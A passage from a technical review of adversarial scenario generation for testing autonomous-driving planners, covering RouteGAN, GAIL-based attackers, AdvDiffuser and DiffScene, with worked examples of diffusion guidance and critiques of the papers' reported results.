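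Cao and colleagues also fed the false forecasts to two planners. A rule-based planner crashed in 26 of 150 scenes when it followed a single six-second plan, and in 12 when it replanned every half second. The other planner, which used model predictive control, crashed in 10 scenes without replanning and 7 with it, but left the drivable area in 43 scenes without replanning and 23 with it. So although the attack nearly doubled one predictor's forecast error, the planners crashed in at most 8 per cent of scenes when they replanned. Even this may overstate the attack's effect, because the other cars replayed their recordings and the results don't include a crash count without the attack.

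### How RouteGAN learns to drive dangerously

*Diverse Critical Interaction Generation for Planning and Planner Evaluation* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2021) counts collisions between a planner and a generated driver. The model, RouteGAN, controls one car, and a planner chosen by the tester controls the other. A style variable adjusts how dangerously the generated driver behaves.

The generator starts with a bird's-eye image of the road, the adversarial car's position, the expected destination of the planner's car, the style variable and random noise. It combines these into a hidden vector, which serves as its memory of the scene. At fixed intervals, it receives the current position of the planner's car, updates the memory and outputs one waypoint for the adversarial car. The adversarial car can therefore respond when the planner's car slows down.

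Each number in the style variable $q$ runs from −2 to 2. The first one, $q^{(1)}$, controls danger, and in one of the examples the second bends the path to one side or the other. To attach a meaning to $q^{(1)}$, Yin and colleagues split the discriminator into three branches. The "valid" branch looks at one car's waypoints and the road, and separates recorded driving from generated driving. The "safe" branch looks at both cars, accepts recorded interactions that were safe, and rejects generated ones as well as recorded ones that were critical. The "critical" branch does the reverse with the two kinds of recording. Training adjusts the generator to increase

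$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log D_{valid}(\tilde x_1, y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\log D_{safe}(x_2, \tilde x_1)\big]_{q^{(1)}<0} + \mathbb{E}\big[\log D_{critical}(x_2, \tilde x_1)\big]_{q^{(1)}>0}$$

where $\tilde x_1$ stands for the generated waypoints, $x_2$ for the other car's and $y$ for the road image. A negative style value earns credit for fooling the safe branch, and a positive one for fooling the critical branch. The weight $\alpha$ can be set below 1 so that the generator isn't held too closely to the one manoeuvre that a recorded scene happens to show, such as driving straight on.

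This formula doesn't include the planner under test, unlike DiffScene's objective and the searches of KING and Strive. RouteGAN learns what dangerous interactions look like in general, so a tester can use it on a new planner without retraining, and the crashes it produces don't depend on the quirks of an earlier target. However, it can find a flaw peculiar to one planner only by chance.

The training objective has two more terms. The first discourages the generator from ignoring $q$, which it can easily do if $q$ doesn't help it fool the discriminator. An auxiliary network tries to reconstruct $q$ from the finished path, and the term penalizes both networks for errors. The second, the road term, represents each waypoint as a soft-edged spot on the map and penalizes the part that falls off the road. Yin and colleagues update the discriminator four times for every update of the generator and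 the auxiliary network.

The generator's output is still only a handful of points. RouteGAN joins the first two with a straight line and the later ones with Bézier curves:

$$\gamma(t) = (1-t)^2 P_0 + 2t(1-t)\,C + t^2 P_1, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

$P_0$ and $P_1$ are consecutive waypoints, and $C$ is the point where the car's line of travel at $P_0$ meets its line of travel at $P_1$. The curve therefore leaves $P_0$ in the direction the car is already heading. Yin and colleagues found it crucial to generate only waypoints, because this focused the network on the overall shape of a manoeuvre.

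A smooth path can still be undrivable. A Bézier curve doesn't limit speed, braking force or turning circle, and RouteGAN doesn't use a bicycle model to impose those limits. If two waypoints are too far apart, the car still covers the distance in the time allowed. The discriminator and the road term also evaluate only the waypoints, so neither penalises a curve that cuts across a kerb between two of them.

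Training the critical branch requires critical examples, and the two datasets, Argoverse and INTERACTION, contain too few. Yin and colleagues make more from safe recordings. In some, they shift the timestamps so that two cars that passed through the same spot at different times now arrive together. In others, they bend one car's path slightly until it crosses the other's. The resulting collision courses consist mostly of real driving, but in the time-shifted examples neither driver reacts to the car now in front of them. A model trained on such data may well learn to associate dangerous driving with inattention.

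When RouteGAN's car starts behind the other car, raising the style value makes it speed up and rear-end that car. It also stops giving way at a roundabout and drifts into the other lane when meeting oncoming traffic. When it starts in front, it eventually stops in the middle of the road or even reverses. Inattentive drivers fail to give way, but drivers very rarely reverse towards moving traffic. Yin and colleagues illustrate the behaviour with pictures and don't measure how far it departs from recorded driving, so their description of it as natural rests mostly on the design of the discriminator.

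### What the collision rates measure

To see how much the target matters, Yin and colleagues ran RouteGAN against two simple planners and a car that replays its recorded path. The first planner, the intelligent driver model (IDM), is a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed, the gap to the car ahead and how fast that gap is closing. The second, an A\* planner, searches for the best acceleration at each time step. Both planners follow the recorded route and change only their speed.

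| Style value $q^{(1)}$ | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed path | 4.2% | 9.1% | 47.1% | 88.6% | 95.3% |
| IDM | 1.4% | 3.0% | 8.7% | 18.1% | 24.4% |
| A\* | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 4.8% | 6.5% |

The style variable works, since collisions rise from left to right in every row, but the choice of target matters at least as much. At the most dangerous setting, IDM crashed about a quarter as often as the replayed car, and A\* about a fifteenth as often. The 95.3 per cent mainly shows that RouteGAN can steer into the path of a car that never reacts, so quoting it as RouteGAN's success rate against planners would badly overstate the danger.

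The low figures for A\* count in the test's favour. Most of the crashes must have been avoidable by changing speed alone, so the scenarios were largely solvable, and they also distinguish a weaker planner from a better one. The IDM crashes have a cause that a developer could fix. IDM treats the adversarial car as if it were travelling along IDM's own route, so it misjudges traffic that crosses its path at a junction.

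It is unclear how a modern planner would perform, because neither A\* nor IDM learns from data and all three targets could follow their chosen path perfectly. Testers also can't treat a style value of zero (the middle column) as a neutral baseline for ordinary driving, since it led to collisions with the replayed car in almost half the scenes.

### Imitating human drivers, then rewarding crashes

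A driver model trained only to copy recorded actions, known as behavioural cloning, tends to go wrong over time. A small steering error brings the car closer to the edge of the road, where the recordings contain few examples to copy, so the next error is larger. *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks* (Kuefler, Morton and colleagues, 2017) addressed this with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). The generator in GAIL is a driving policy, which chooses acceleration and turning at each moment in a simulator. The discriminator takes the situation and the chosen action and estimates whether they came from a human driver.

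Since the simulator provides no gradients, the policy learns by reinforcement learning, with the reward

$$\tilde r(s,a) = -\log\big(1 - D(s,a)\big)$$

for taking action $a$ in situation $s$. The more human the discriminator judges the action to be, the larger the reward. A policy that drifts towards the verge still receives a reward signal there, and can learn to steer back. Kuefler and colleagues trained theirs on NGSIM recordings of two Californian motorways. It collided and left the road less often than earlier imitation models, and changed lanes about as often as human drivers do. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a review of traffic models, notes that the improvement over behavioural cloning was greatest in longer simulations.

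A GAIL driver imitates and doesn't attack. Hao, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors*, turned one into an attacker's conscience, so to speak. They trained a GAIL policy on human driving and froze it. They then trained a separate adversarial policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, using the reward

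$$R_t = R_{adv,t} + \varpi\, R_{nat,t}, \qquad R_{nat,t} = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{M - KL(G \,\|\, \pi)}{M},\, 0,\, 1\right)$$

$R_{adv}$ grows as the adversarial car gets closer to the ego vehicle, and includes a bonus of 1 for hitting the ego vehicle and a penalty of 1 for hitting anyone else. $R_{nat}$ falls as the Kullback–Leibler divergence grows between the action distributions of the frozen human model $G$ and the attacker $\pi$ in the same situation. The divergence is scaled by $M$, set to 25. In the experiments, the weight $\varpi$ on $R_{nat}$ was 0.02, so driving like a human could add at most 0.02 to the reward at each step, while getting closer to the ego vehicle could add almost 1.

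Even this small term changed the attacker's behaviour. Over 2,000 simulations, mainly on the motorway, the collision rate was 42.17 per cent, compared with 62.84 per cent for the same attacker trained on $R_{adv}$ alone. Collisions with bystanders fell from 9.09 to 5.79 per cent. The attacker's acceleration ranged from −4.94 to 6.25 metres per second squared, compared with −6.69 to 10.58 without the term and −3.09 to 2.08 for ordinary simulated traffic.

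The human prior therefore reduced crashes by about a third and removed some of the most extreme driving, but the attacker still accelerated up to three times as hard as normal traffic. Its steering reached about 1.6 radians (roughly 90 degrees), more than twice the normal range. If that figure is a front-wheel angle, an ordinary car can't reach it. Hao and colleagues set no limit on the attacker's actions, and penalising unusual behaviour is a poor substitute for one.

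They also sorted the crashes into ten types. The attacker without the prior produced T-shaped, rear-to-rear and very fast rear-end collisions, which they call counter-intuitive. The attacker with the prior produced none of these, which is evidence that the prior changes the kind of crash as well as the number. The excluded types may not all be unrealistic, though, because cars do hit each other side-on at real junctions.

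The headline claim of a 44 per cent "efficiency gain" is weaker. It comes from adding the naturalness and danger rewards with weights that the paper doesn't state. The same calculation gives a gain of only 1 per cent on INTERACTION, which covers urban junctions. With equal weights, the motorway gain is still about 43 per cent, but the junction result becomes a loss of about 12 per cent. The method avoids a loss at junctions only if naturalness gets almost two thirds of the total weight. Training also increased the naturalness score itself, so a high score is to be expected, and the acceleration figures are a fairer check.

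The ego vehicle in these experiments followed IDM and a similar formula for changing lanes. Unlike RouteGAN, the attacker was trained against this driver, so its collision rate may partly reflect adaptation to it.

### How these methods fail

**Mode collapse.** Testers can't detect mode collapse from the collision rate, because a generator that repeats the same successful cut-in every time scores very well. They have to vary the inputs and check whether the manoeuvres change, or sort the crashes by type as Hao and colleagues did. RouteGAN's "safe" and "critical" branches receive each pair of paths after a random rotation, so that they can't rely on one viewpoint. Yin and colleagues credit the rotation and the separate branches with avoiding collapse. The auxiliary network adds some protection, since it can recover the style variable only if different styles lead to different paths, but it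 doesn't stop the generator from ignoring the random noise.

Cao and colleagues consider the shortage of dangerous examples a fundamental limitation of generative methods, because almost all driving datasets contain only safe scenes. *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) makes the same criticism of models trained to copy recorded traffic. RouteGAN's manufactured examples and the crash reward of Hao and colleagues both work around the shortage by introducing danger from outside the data. The discriminator can then assess whether the ordinary part of the driving is realistic, but it has little real data for assessing the last second before a crash.

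**Rejecting what is rare but real.** This problem would remain even with perfect training. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that, for a given generator, the best possible discriminator outputs

$$D(x) = \frac{p_{data}(x)}{p_{data}(x) + p_{gen}(x)}$$

where $p_{data}$ and $p_{gen}$ are the frequencies of a behaviour in the recordings and in the generated traffic. Suppose that human drivers brake to a sudden halt in one recorded scene out of a thousand, and that an attack uses this manoeuvre in one scene out of ten. The discriminator's output is then about 0.01. It is correct, because a sudden halt in this mixture almost certainly came from the generator, but the manoeuvre is still one that people perform. A discriminator measures how typical a behaviour is, and an attack needs behaviour that is possible but untypical.

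RouteGAN reduces the conflict by comparing dangerous driving with a separate set of dangerous examples. Hao and colleagues make it worse in one respect by excluding from the training data any run that ended in a collision or off the road. Their model of human driving is therefore trained only on uneventful runs, so the attacker loses reward when it drives as a real driver does just before an accident.

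**Unstable rewards.** GAIL's reward rises from 0.7 when the discriminator's score is 0.5 to 4.6 at 0.99 and 9.2 at 0.9999. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, describes how an overconfident discriminator can give a near-perfect score to a poor action early in training, causing a spike in reward that destabilises the policy. One remedy is to clip the extreme values. Rewards can also be too low. *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025), which uses a relative of GAIL called adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, reports that the discriminator usually recognises generated driving, so the expected reward is negative unless the formula is corrected. If a collision ends the simulation, a simulated driver that loses reward at every step can lose less in total by crashing early, and a traffic prior that learned to do this would be a bad judge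 of natural driving.

### Where GANs are still in use

By 2025, diffusion models had largely replaced GANs for generating adversarial trajectories. Song and colleagues cite three GAN-based works on critical driving scenarios, including RouteGAN, and a longer list of diffusion methods. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* describes GANs as most effective for changing the appearance of existing data, such as the weather or lighting. It describes them as less reliable for long interactions between several vehicles, where their output can lose consistency over time or include impossible accelerations. Some researchers still use GANs to generate motion, and the survey includes one that produces the trajectories leading up to crashes at intersections.

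The label "GAN" has become unreliable. In its section on GANs for safety-critical scenarios, the survey includes LD-Scene, which it describes as a diffusion method guided by a language model. It also includes *RCG* (2025), which samples 32 candidate paths from a trajectory predictor called DenseTNT and chooses among them with a score learned partly from crash data. Neither method needs a discriminator to produce its paths, and neither does SAGA, although it uses GAN terminology.

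The discriminator has stayed in use longer as a source of reward. *Generative Modeling of Adversarial Lane-Change Scenario* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines GAIL with PPO to produce dangerous lane changes, and reports behaviour that is both more adversarial and natural, judged by collisions, accelerations and lane changes. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* covers GAIL variants that control many vehicles at once or separate different driving styles. All of these methods train in closed loop, because the discriminator scores driving that the policy produces in the simulator.

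## Steering a diffusion model with a learned reward: AdvDiffuser and DiffScene

AdvDiffuser and DiffScene both train a diffusion model on ordinary traffic. They steer it toward dangerous trajectories only during generation, using a second network that estimates how much harm an unfinished trajectory will cause.

AdvDiffuser and DiffScene both adapt Diffuser, a planner for robots and other simulated agents. In *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, Janner, Du and colleagues (2022) trained a diffusion model on trajectories and a separate network to predict how much reward a trajectory would earn. They then used the reward network to steer the diffusion model towards trajectories that solved a task. The two attacks steer towards trajectories that cause a crash instead. Xu and colleagues presented an early version of DiffScene at a workshop in 2023, AdvDiffuser appeared in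 2024, and the full DiffScene paper followed in 2025.

### How guidance shifts a denoising step

The attacker wants trajectories that are both likely in ordinary traffic and harmful to the ego vehicle. Janner and colleagues express this kind of goal as a product, which for an objective $J$ becomes

$$\tilde p(\tau) \propto p(\tau)\, e^{J(\tau)}$$

where $p(\tau)$ is the probability of trajectory $\tau$ under the traffic model. Raising $J$ by 1 makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as common relative to the others. A trajectory that the traffic model never produces stays at zero, however harmful it would be. In this ideal form, guidance can make rare driving common but can't invent new driving.

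Nobody can sample from this product exactly in practice, so both attacks approximate it one denoising step at a time. An ordinary step draws the next, slightly cleaner sample $x$ from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\Sigma$. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, replace the objective near $\mu$ with a straight line of slope $g$. The logarithm of the product is then, up to a constant,

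$$-\tfrac12 (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu) + (x-\mu)^\top g \;=\; -\tfrac12 (x-\mu-\Sigma g)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu-\Sigma g) + \text{constant}$$

The right-hand side describes another bell curve with the same variance, whose mean has moved by $\Sigma g$. The guided step is therefore

$$x_{k-1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu + s\,\Sigma g,\; \Sigma), \qquad g = \nabla J(\mu)$$

The scale $s$ is 1 in the derivation, but users can raise it to push harder.

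Suppose $x$ is a single number, the sideways position of the adversarial vehicle in metres. The traffic model outputs a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.04 (a standard deviation of 0.2). If the gradient is 2.5, guidance shifts the mean by 0.04 × 2.5 = 0.10, or half a standard deviation, to 0.50. Even without guidance, the model would draw a value of 0.50 or more about 31 per cent of the time.

A gradient of 25 would move the mean to 1.40, five standard deviations above its original value. The unguided model would draw a value that high about once in 3.5 million samples.

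After the small shift, the next denoising step starts from a value that could easily have arisen without guidance. The network learned from similar inputs, so it can adjust the rest of the trajectory to fit, for instance by turning the car's heading to match its new position. After the large shift, the input is unlike anything in training, and the network's estimate of the noise may be badly wrong.

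Small shifts in the same direction still add up. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between a guided step and an unguided one is half the square of the shift, measured in standard deviations, which gives 0.125 for the small shift and 12.5 for the large one. If the variance stays constant, ten small shifts cover the same distance as the large one but add only a tenth as much divergence. The denoiser can also undo part of each small shift before the next.

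The straight-line approximation is another reason to keep steps small. Dhariwal and Nichol assume that the objective bends little across the width of the bell curve, which is reasonable when there are many steps, each with a tiny variance. *Diffusion Models* (2025), a mathematical introduction, gives the same rule as a first-order result for small steps. If the objective in the example is the parabola $J(x) = -5(x-0.65)^2$, which has a slope of 2.5 at 0.40 and peaks at 0.65, the exact product has a mean of 0.47, so the formula's 0.50 overshoots slightly. If the objective is ten times as strong, the exact mean is 0.60, but the formula gives 1.40, far beyond the peak.

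Users often need a large guidance scale to get the result they want. Dhariwal and Nichol guided an image generator with a classifier, using the log-probability of the desired label as the objective. At a scale of 1, the classifier gave the desired label a probability of about 50 per cent, but the images didn't look like the intended objects. At a scale of 10, they did, and the probability rose to nearly 100 per cent. But recall, which measures how much of the variety in real images the generator covers, fell from 0.65 to 0.44. A similar loss of variety in traffic scenarios would leave the tester with fewer kinds of crash.

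The derivation also requires fresh random noise at each step. Dhariwal and Nichol warn that it doesn't hold for DDIM, a faster sampler that can run without noise. AdvDiffuser uses DDIM's formula for the mean but adds noise at each step, so the shift still applies.

### Why the objective needs a second network

The simplest objective would be 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, but its gradient is zero almost everywhere because moving a car by a centimetre usually doesn't change the outcome. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, analyse a model that produces two well-separated groups of outcomes equally often, with a fixed penalty on one group. Gradient guidance still puts half the samples in the penalised group, however large the penalty. Generating $n$ samples and keeping the best raises the share in the unpenalised group to $1-2^{-n}$, which is 97 per cent for five samples.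 A tester could also generate several traffic scenarios and keep the best, but would have to run each one against the planner.

Another difficulty is that the planner, which controls whether the ego vehicle brakes in time, may not supply gradients. KING leaves the planner's response out of its gradient, and Strive builds a differentiable copy of the planner's path. AdvDiffuser and DiffScene train a network on example scenarios to predict their outcomes. The network's predictions change smoothly with the trajectory, even where the real outcome jumps from a near miss to a crash, so the attacker always has a gradient to follow, though its usefulness depends on the accuracy of the predictions.

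### AdvDiffuser's traffic model

AdvDiffuser first uses a context encoder to compress each vehicle's surrounding map and last two seconds of motion into a vector $h_i$. A two-layer graph network then passes information between every pair of vehicles, producing a code $z_i$ for each vehicle that depends on what the others are doing. If the model generated each car separately, two cars approaching the same gap might both take it.

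The diffusion model then generates a latent code for each vehicle, using $h_i$ and $z_i$ as context. During training, Xie and colleagues obtain the clean codes from an additional encoder, which takes the recorded past and future as input. The denoiser therefore learns which codes correspond to the driving that followed in each situation. The attack doesn't need this encoder because the denoiser supplies the codes.

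A decoder turns the finished codes into motion step by step. At each step, it outputs an acceleration and a steering angle for every vehicle, calculates the vehicles' new positions with a bicycle model, and updates its memory of the scene. Another graph network keeps the vehicles' movements consistent with one another. Guidance changes the codes before they reach the decoder, so the resulting motion still follows the bicycle model. But guidance can produce a code unlike any in training, just as Strive's search can.

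Xie and colleagues first train the denoiser and the other parts separately, then train everything together. The joint loss combines the usual variational-autoencoder terms, the error in the estimated noise and a penalty for collisions in the generated traffic. The penalty makes sense for simulating ordinary driving, but it also trains the model to avoid the collisions that the attack is meant to cause. Guidance has to counteract both this training and the scarcity of crashes in the recordings.

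### A reward model for collisions

The attack itself comes from a small network that Xie and colleagues train by Q-learning. This is a reinforcement-learning method that estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. In AdvDiffuser, the situation is the context $(h,z)$ and the action is the partly denoised latent code. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_Q = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(R_t + \gamma \max_{a} Q(s_{t+1},a) - Q(s_t,a_t)\big)^2\Big]$$

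where $R_t$ is the reward at time $t$ and $\gamma$ reduces the value of later rewards. The term with the maximum is the network's own estimate of the best that could follow. It allows the network to give credit to a manoeuvre before the crash happens. With $\gamma = 0.9$, for example, a crash worth 1 that happens three time steps later is worth 0.73 now.

The reward is

$$R_t = R_{adv} - P_{coll}$$

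$R_{adv}$ rewards collisions that involve the ego vehicle. $P_{coll}$ penalises background vehicles for hitting each other or leaving the drivable area, but not for hitting the ego vehicle. Without this penalty, the attack could learn to cause a pile-up in the ego vehicle's path, and the test would depend on several other drivers making gross errors at once. Xie and colleagues measure collisions with a formula based on distance, so the reward changes gradually as two vehicles approach.

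AdvDiffuser first trains its reward model on recorded scenes. In each scene, a randomly chosen target vehicle repeats its recorded motion while the decoder drives the others using random codes. The network is thus learning to hit a car that never reacts, which RouteGAN's results showed to be much easier than hitting a planner. AdvDiffuser therefore needs a warm-up period against the new planner so that the reward model can learn from the planner's actual reactions.

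The maximum in the loss is harder to compute here than in many uses of Q-learning. An agent that can only turn left or right has two values to compare, but there are infinitely many possible latent codes, so finding the best one requires a search. That search tends to find codes whose value the network overestimates, and these errors then enter the targets for the next round of training.

### What separating realism from hostility achieves

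AdvDiffuser uses a diffusion model to keep scenarios realistic and a reward model to make them hostile. The diffusion model, which needs a large set of recordings and most of the training, can therefore stay the same for every planner. Janner and colleagues saw the same advantage in Diffuser, where one trajectory model could serve several tasks. By contrast, the adversarial policy of Hao and colleagues uses one network for both realism and hostility, so adapting it to a new planner could also change how naturally it drives.

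The separation isn't complete, because AdvDiffuser's reward model penalises background crashes and driving off the road, which are partly questions of realism, and the traffic model is itself trained to avoid collisions. Keeping the traffic model fixed also doesn't guarantee equally realistic attacks, because realism depends on how strongly the reward model steers the traffic. Making a more capable planner crash may require larger gradients, which could take the traffic further from normal driving. Testers should therefore measure realism again each time they adapt the reward model.

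### Traffic without guidance

To test the traffic model on its own, Xie and colleagues turned guidance off and generated ten samples for each nuScenes scene. They compared these samples with traffic from AdvSim, Strive, and a version of their own model that applied diffusion directly to trajectories. All the models used the same type of context encoder.

| Model | End-point error of the closest sample | Spread of end points | Difference in speed distribution | Vehicle collisions |
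|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvSim | 5.49 m | 3.12 m | 0.0089 | 0.87% |
| Strive | 2.70 m | 14.48 m | 0.0096 | 0.16% |
| Diffusion on trajectories | 931 m | 3,549 m | 0.2127 | 0.69% |
| AdvDiffuser | 2.21 m | 14.66 m | 0.0081 | 0.02% |

The first column shows how far the best of the ten samples ended from the recorded positions. The speed column gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

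Diffusion on trajectories failed. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 180 metres in six seconds, so no plausible manoeuvre could produce an error of 931 metres. The large spread isn't useful variety, because most of it must come from cars ending up in impossible places. Vehicles in this version hit obstacles or left the drivable area 22.82 per cent of the time, only about twice the rate for AdvDiffuser (11.89 per cent), so a minority of wildly wrong samples may account for most of the average error.

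Xie and colleagues conclude that diffusion applied directly to trajectories may not cover real scenarios well. Their result is good evidence for using latent codes in this model, but it doesn't show that diffusion on trajectories can't work. Diffuser and DiffScene both denoise trajectories directly and produce usable results. The direct version may have failed because it lacked the decoder, or because of some other detail of how the network represented positions.

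The improvement over Strive is much smaller. AdvDiffuser's best sample ended about half a metre closer to the recording than Strive's, and the spread of end points was almost the same. Most of the realism may therefore come from the latent codes and bicycle model that the two methods share, with diffusion adding a little. Xie and colleagues attribute the high rate of obstacle collisions, 11.89 per cent even for AdvDiffuser, to roadside parked cars in the dataset.

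### How DiffScene generates an attack

DiffScene's diffusion model works directly on the whole table of states and actions, without latent codes or a decoder. Xu and colleagues train it to reconstruct the clean trajectory from a noisy one. The denoising formula doesn't guarantee that the acceleration at one moment produces the speed at the next. The model has to learn that relationship from its training trajectories, whereas AdvDiffuser enforces it with a bicycle model.

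The attack repeats the following steps until no noise remains:

1. The diffusion model produces a cleaner version of the adversarial vehicle's trajectory.
2. A second network predicts how well that trajectory meets the attacker's objective. DiffScene moves the trajectory along the gradient of the prediction, then recomputes the gradient and moves it again, for a chosen number of optimisation steps.
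3. DiffScene resets the first state in the table to the vehicle's real starting state, so that the trajectory begins in the right place.
4. The result becomes the input to the next denoising step.

The objective combines three goals:

$$J = \lambda_s J_{safe} + \lambda_f J_{fun} + \lambda_c J_{con}$$

$$J_{safe} = -D + \eta\,\mathbf{1}_{collision}, \qquad J_{fun} = r, \qquad J_{con} = -\sum_t |v_t - v^*|$$

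In the safety term, $D$ is the smallest distance between the adversarial vehicle and the ego vehicle, and $\eta$ is a bonus for a collision. Including the distance rewards the adversarial vehicle for getting closer to the ego vehicle even when they don't collide. The functionality term $r$ is the share of its route that the ego vehicle fails to complete. The constraint term penalises any difference between the adversarial vehicle's speed $v_t$ and a typical speed $v^*$.

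These goals can conflict. An adversarial vehicle that parks across the road scores well on functionality, because the ego vehicle can't get past, but badly on speed. The weights $\lambda$ set how much each goal counts, so two testers using the same software with different weights could get quite different attacks.

Xu and colleagues also suggest constraint terms for acceleration and traffic violations, but didn't use them in their experiments. Anyone implementing these terms should check their signs. The acceleration term is minus the sum of the accelerations, so hard braking, which counts as negative acceleration, would improve the score. The traffic term counts violations, so a positive weight would reward running red lights.

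To train the predictor, Xu and colleagues generated 5,000 trajectories without guidance for each of three traffic situations: crossing a junction, another driver running a red light, and a right turn. They took these from the US road-safety agency's list of common pre-crash situations. They calculated the objective for each trajectory, and of each 5,000 they used 4,000 for training and kept 1,000 for testing. All three situations use the same diffusion model, but each has its own predictor.

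DiffScene does much of its computation before the first attack. If each training trajectory needs one simulation, its three predictors require 15,000 simulations. KING could attack roughly 160 scenes with the same number, at about 95 iterations per scene. DiffScene is likely to save computation only if the tester wants more than about 160 scenarios from the same situations, and a new situation would need another 5,000 trajectories.

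### More optimisation steps, more crashes

DiffScene's main control over the strength of the attack is the number of optimisation steps within each denoising step, which Xu and colleagues varied from 0 to 30. With more steps, the ego vehicle crashed more often, but the adversarial vehicle's path also moved further from normal driving. They measured this deviation by the average gap along the paths and by the Fréchet distance, which is roughly the longest gap between two travellers who each follow one of the paths and stay as close together as they can.

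The one-dimensional example shows why this happens. With the parabola that peaks at 0.65, the first step moves the car from 0.40 to 0.50. If later steps use the same rule, they move it to 0.56 and then about 0.60, and after ten steps it is almost exactly at 0.65. The correct balance between the traffic model and the objective was a mean of 0.47. Recomputing the gradient stops the car from overshooting the peak, but only the next denoising step can pull it back towards ordinary traffic.

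With many optimisation steps, DiffScene resembles KING, although DiffScene's score comes from a learned predictor and its denoiser corrects the trajectory between rounds. How generative the attack is therefore depends partly on the number of steps, so a DiffScene result means little unless the tester also reports that number.

Xu and colleagues present the number of steps as an easy way to balance danger against naturalness. It does let a tester choose the balance, but their measure can't distinguish an unusual path from one that no driver would take. Since their reference is a simulated driver, a realistic human mistake would also increase the distance. A tester would have to inspect some of the trajectories, or compare them with recorded near misses, before deciding how many steps are too many.

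### When the reward model is wrong

Guidance, by design, moves trajectories away from the reward model's training examples. DiffScene's predictor was trained on unguided samples. The planners in Xu and colleagues' tests never crashed in the ordinary scenarios, so if the unguided samples were equally harmless, the training data contained few crashes or none. The predictor would then have had to learn what causes a crash mostly from how close the cars came. The guided scenarios did cause many crashes, so the predictions were useful, but they could still be wrong for an individual trajectory.

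*Stein Diffusion Guidance* (2025) describes a related problem with reward models trained only on clean examples. Noise pushes samples outside the range of those examples, where reward models often overestimate the reward. DiffScene may reduce this mismatch by scoring a prediction of the clean trajectory, but early predictions are made from almost pure noise and are unlikely to resemble finished trajectories. AdvDiffuser scores partly denoised codes. Its reward model was first trained on random codes, so noisy codes may be closer to its training data than a noisy trajectory would be.

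Running the scenario shows whether the predictor was wrong to expect a crash. If the ego vehicle drives past safely, the tester has wasted a simulation but hasn't recorded a false failure. Realism is harder to check, because the simulator counts a crash as a success even if the predictor's error led the adversarial vehicle to take a bizarre path.

Janner and colleagues designed Diffuser partly to avoid a similar problem in older planners. A powerful optimiser tends to exploit a learned model's errors, producing plans that often resemble adversarial examples. Sampling from a diffusion model makes this less likely, but strong guidance reintroduces the optimisation that causes it. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) reports that adversaries trained by reinforcement learning also exploit their rewards, by moving erratically or breaking basic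 traffic rules.

Even a predictor that makes no avoidable errors can give the wrong guidance. *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning* (Lee and Choi, 2025) shows that training with squared error makes the network predict $\mathbb{E}[J]$, the average objective over the clean trajectories that a noisy one might become. Correct guidance requires the gradient of $\log \mathbb{E}[e^{J}]$ instead.

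The difference matters most for attacks, because crashes are rare. Suppose a crash earns a reward of 10 and any other outcome earns 0. If a small change in the noisy trajectory raises the chance of a crash from 1 to 2 per cent, the average reward rises by 0.1, but the correct quantity rises by about 0.69. If the chance rises from 50 to 51 per cent, the average also rises by 0.1, but the correct quantity rises by only 0.02. A guide trained by squared error therefore pushes too weakly when a crash is unlikely and too hard when one is already likely. Raising the scale to strengthen the weak push also strengthens the one that is already too hard.

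Lee and Choi also show that the gradient's error can grow with the square root of the number of dimensions. This may favour AdvDiffuser's short latent codes over DiffScene's full trajectories, although neither paper tests this.

### When guidance overrides the traffic model

In Lee and Choi's experiments, inaccurate guidance caused Diffuser to plan paths straight through maze walls, especially in larger mazes. They corrected this by finding recorded trajectories similar to the one being generated, adding the same amount of noise to them, and projecting the guided sample onto the main directions in which those trajectories varied. In a maze task with a simulated four-legged robot, this correction raised the average score of a two-level version of Diffuser from 55.3 to 86.7.

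Neither a diffusion model nor a bicycle model guarantees that a car won't cross a kerb or barrier. Projecting the manoeuvre onto similar recordings could help, but if those recordings all show safe driving, this may remove the dangerous part of the manoeuvre along with the unrealistic part.

Guidance can also push samples too far and make them too alike, even when the reward is simple and known exactly. Dandapanthula and Boffi study a common shortcut in which the algorithm estimates the finished sample and follows the reward's gradient there. DiffScene does something similar when it scores the predicted clean trajectory. For a normal distribution with a variance of 1 and the reward $-(x-a)^2$, correct guidance moves the mean two-thirds of the way to the target $a$ and reduces the variance to 0.33. The shortcut moves the mean about 8 per cent past the target and reduces the variance to 0.14.

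Dandapanthula and Boffi weaken the guidance while the finished sample is still uncertain and strengthen it towards the end. In the earlier worked step, the same kind of correction would divide the shift of 0.10 by 1.4, which gives the exact mean of 0.47. They tested their version on images, not traffic. One reward was for brightness inside a circle, and ordinary guidance achieved it by removing the welder the picture was supposed to show. The weaker schedule kept the welder and still produced a high reward. It adds no computation, so it would be easy to try in a traffic attack.

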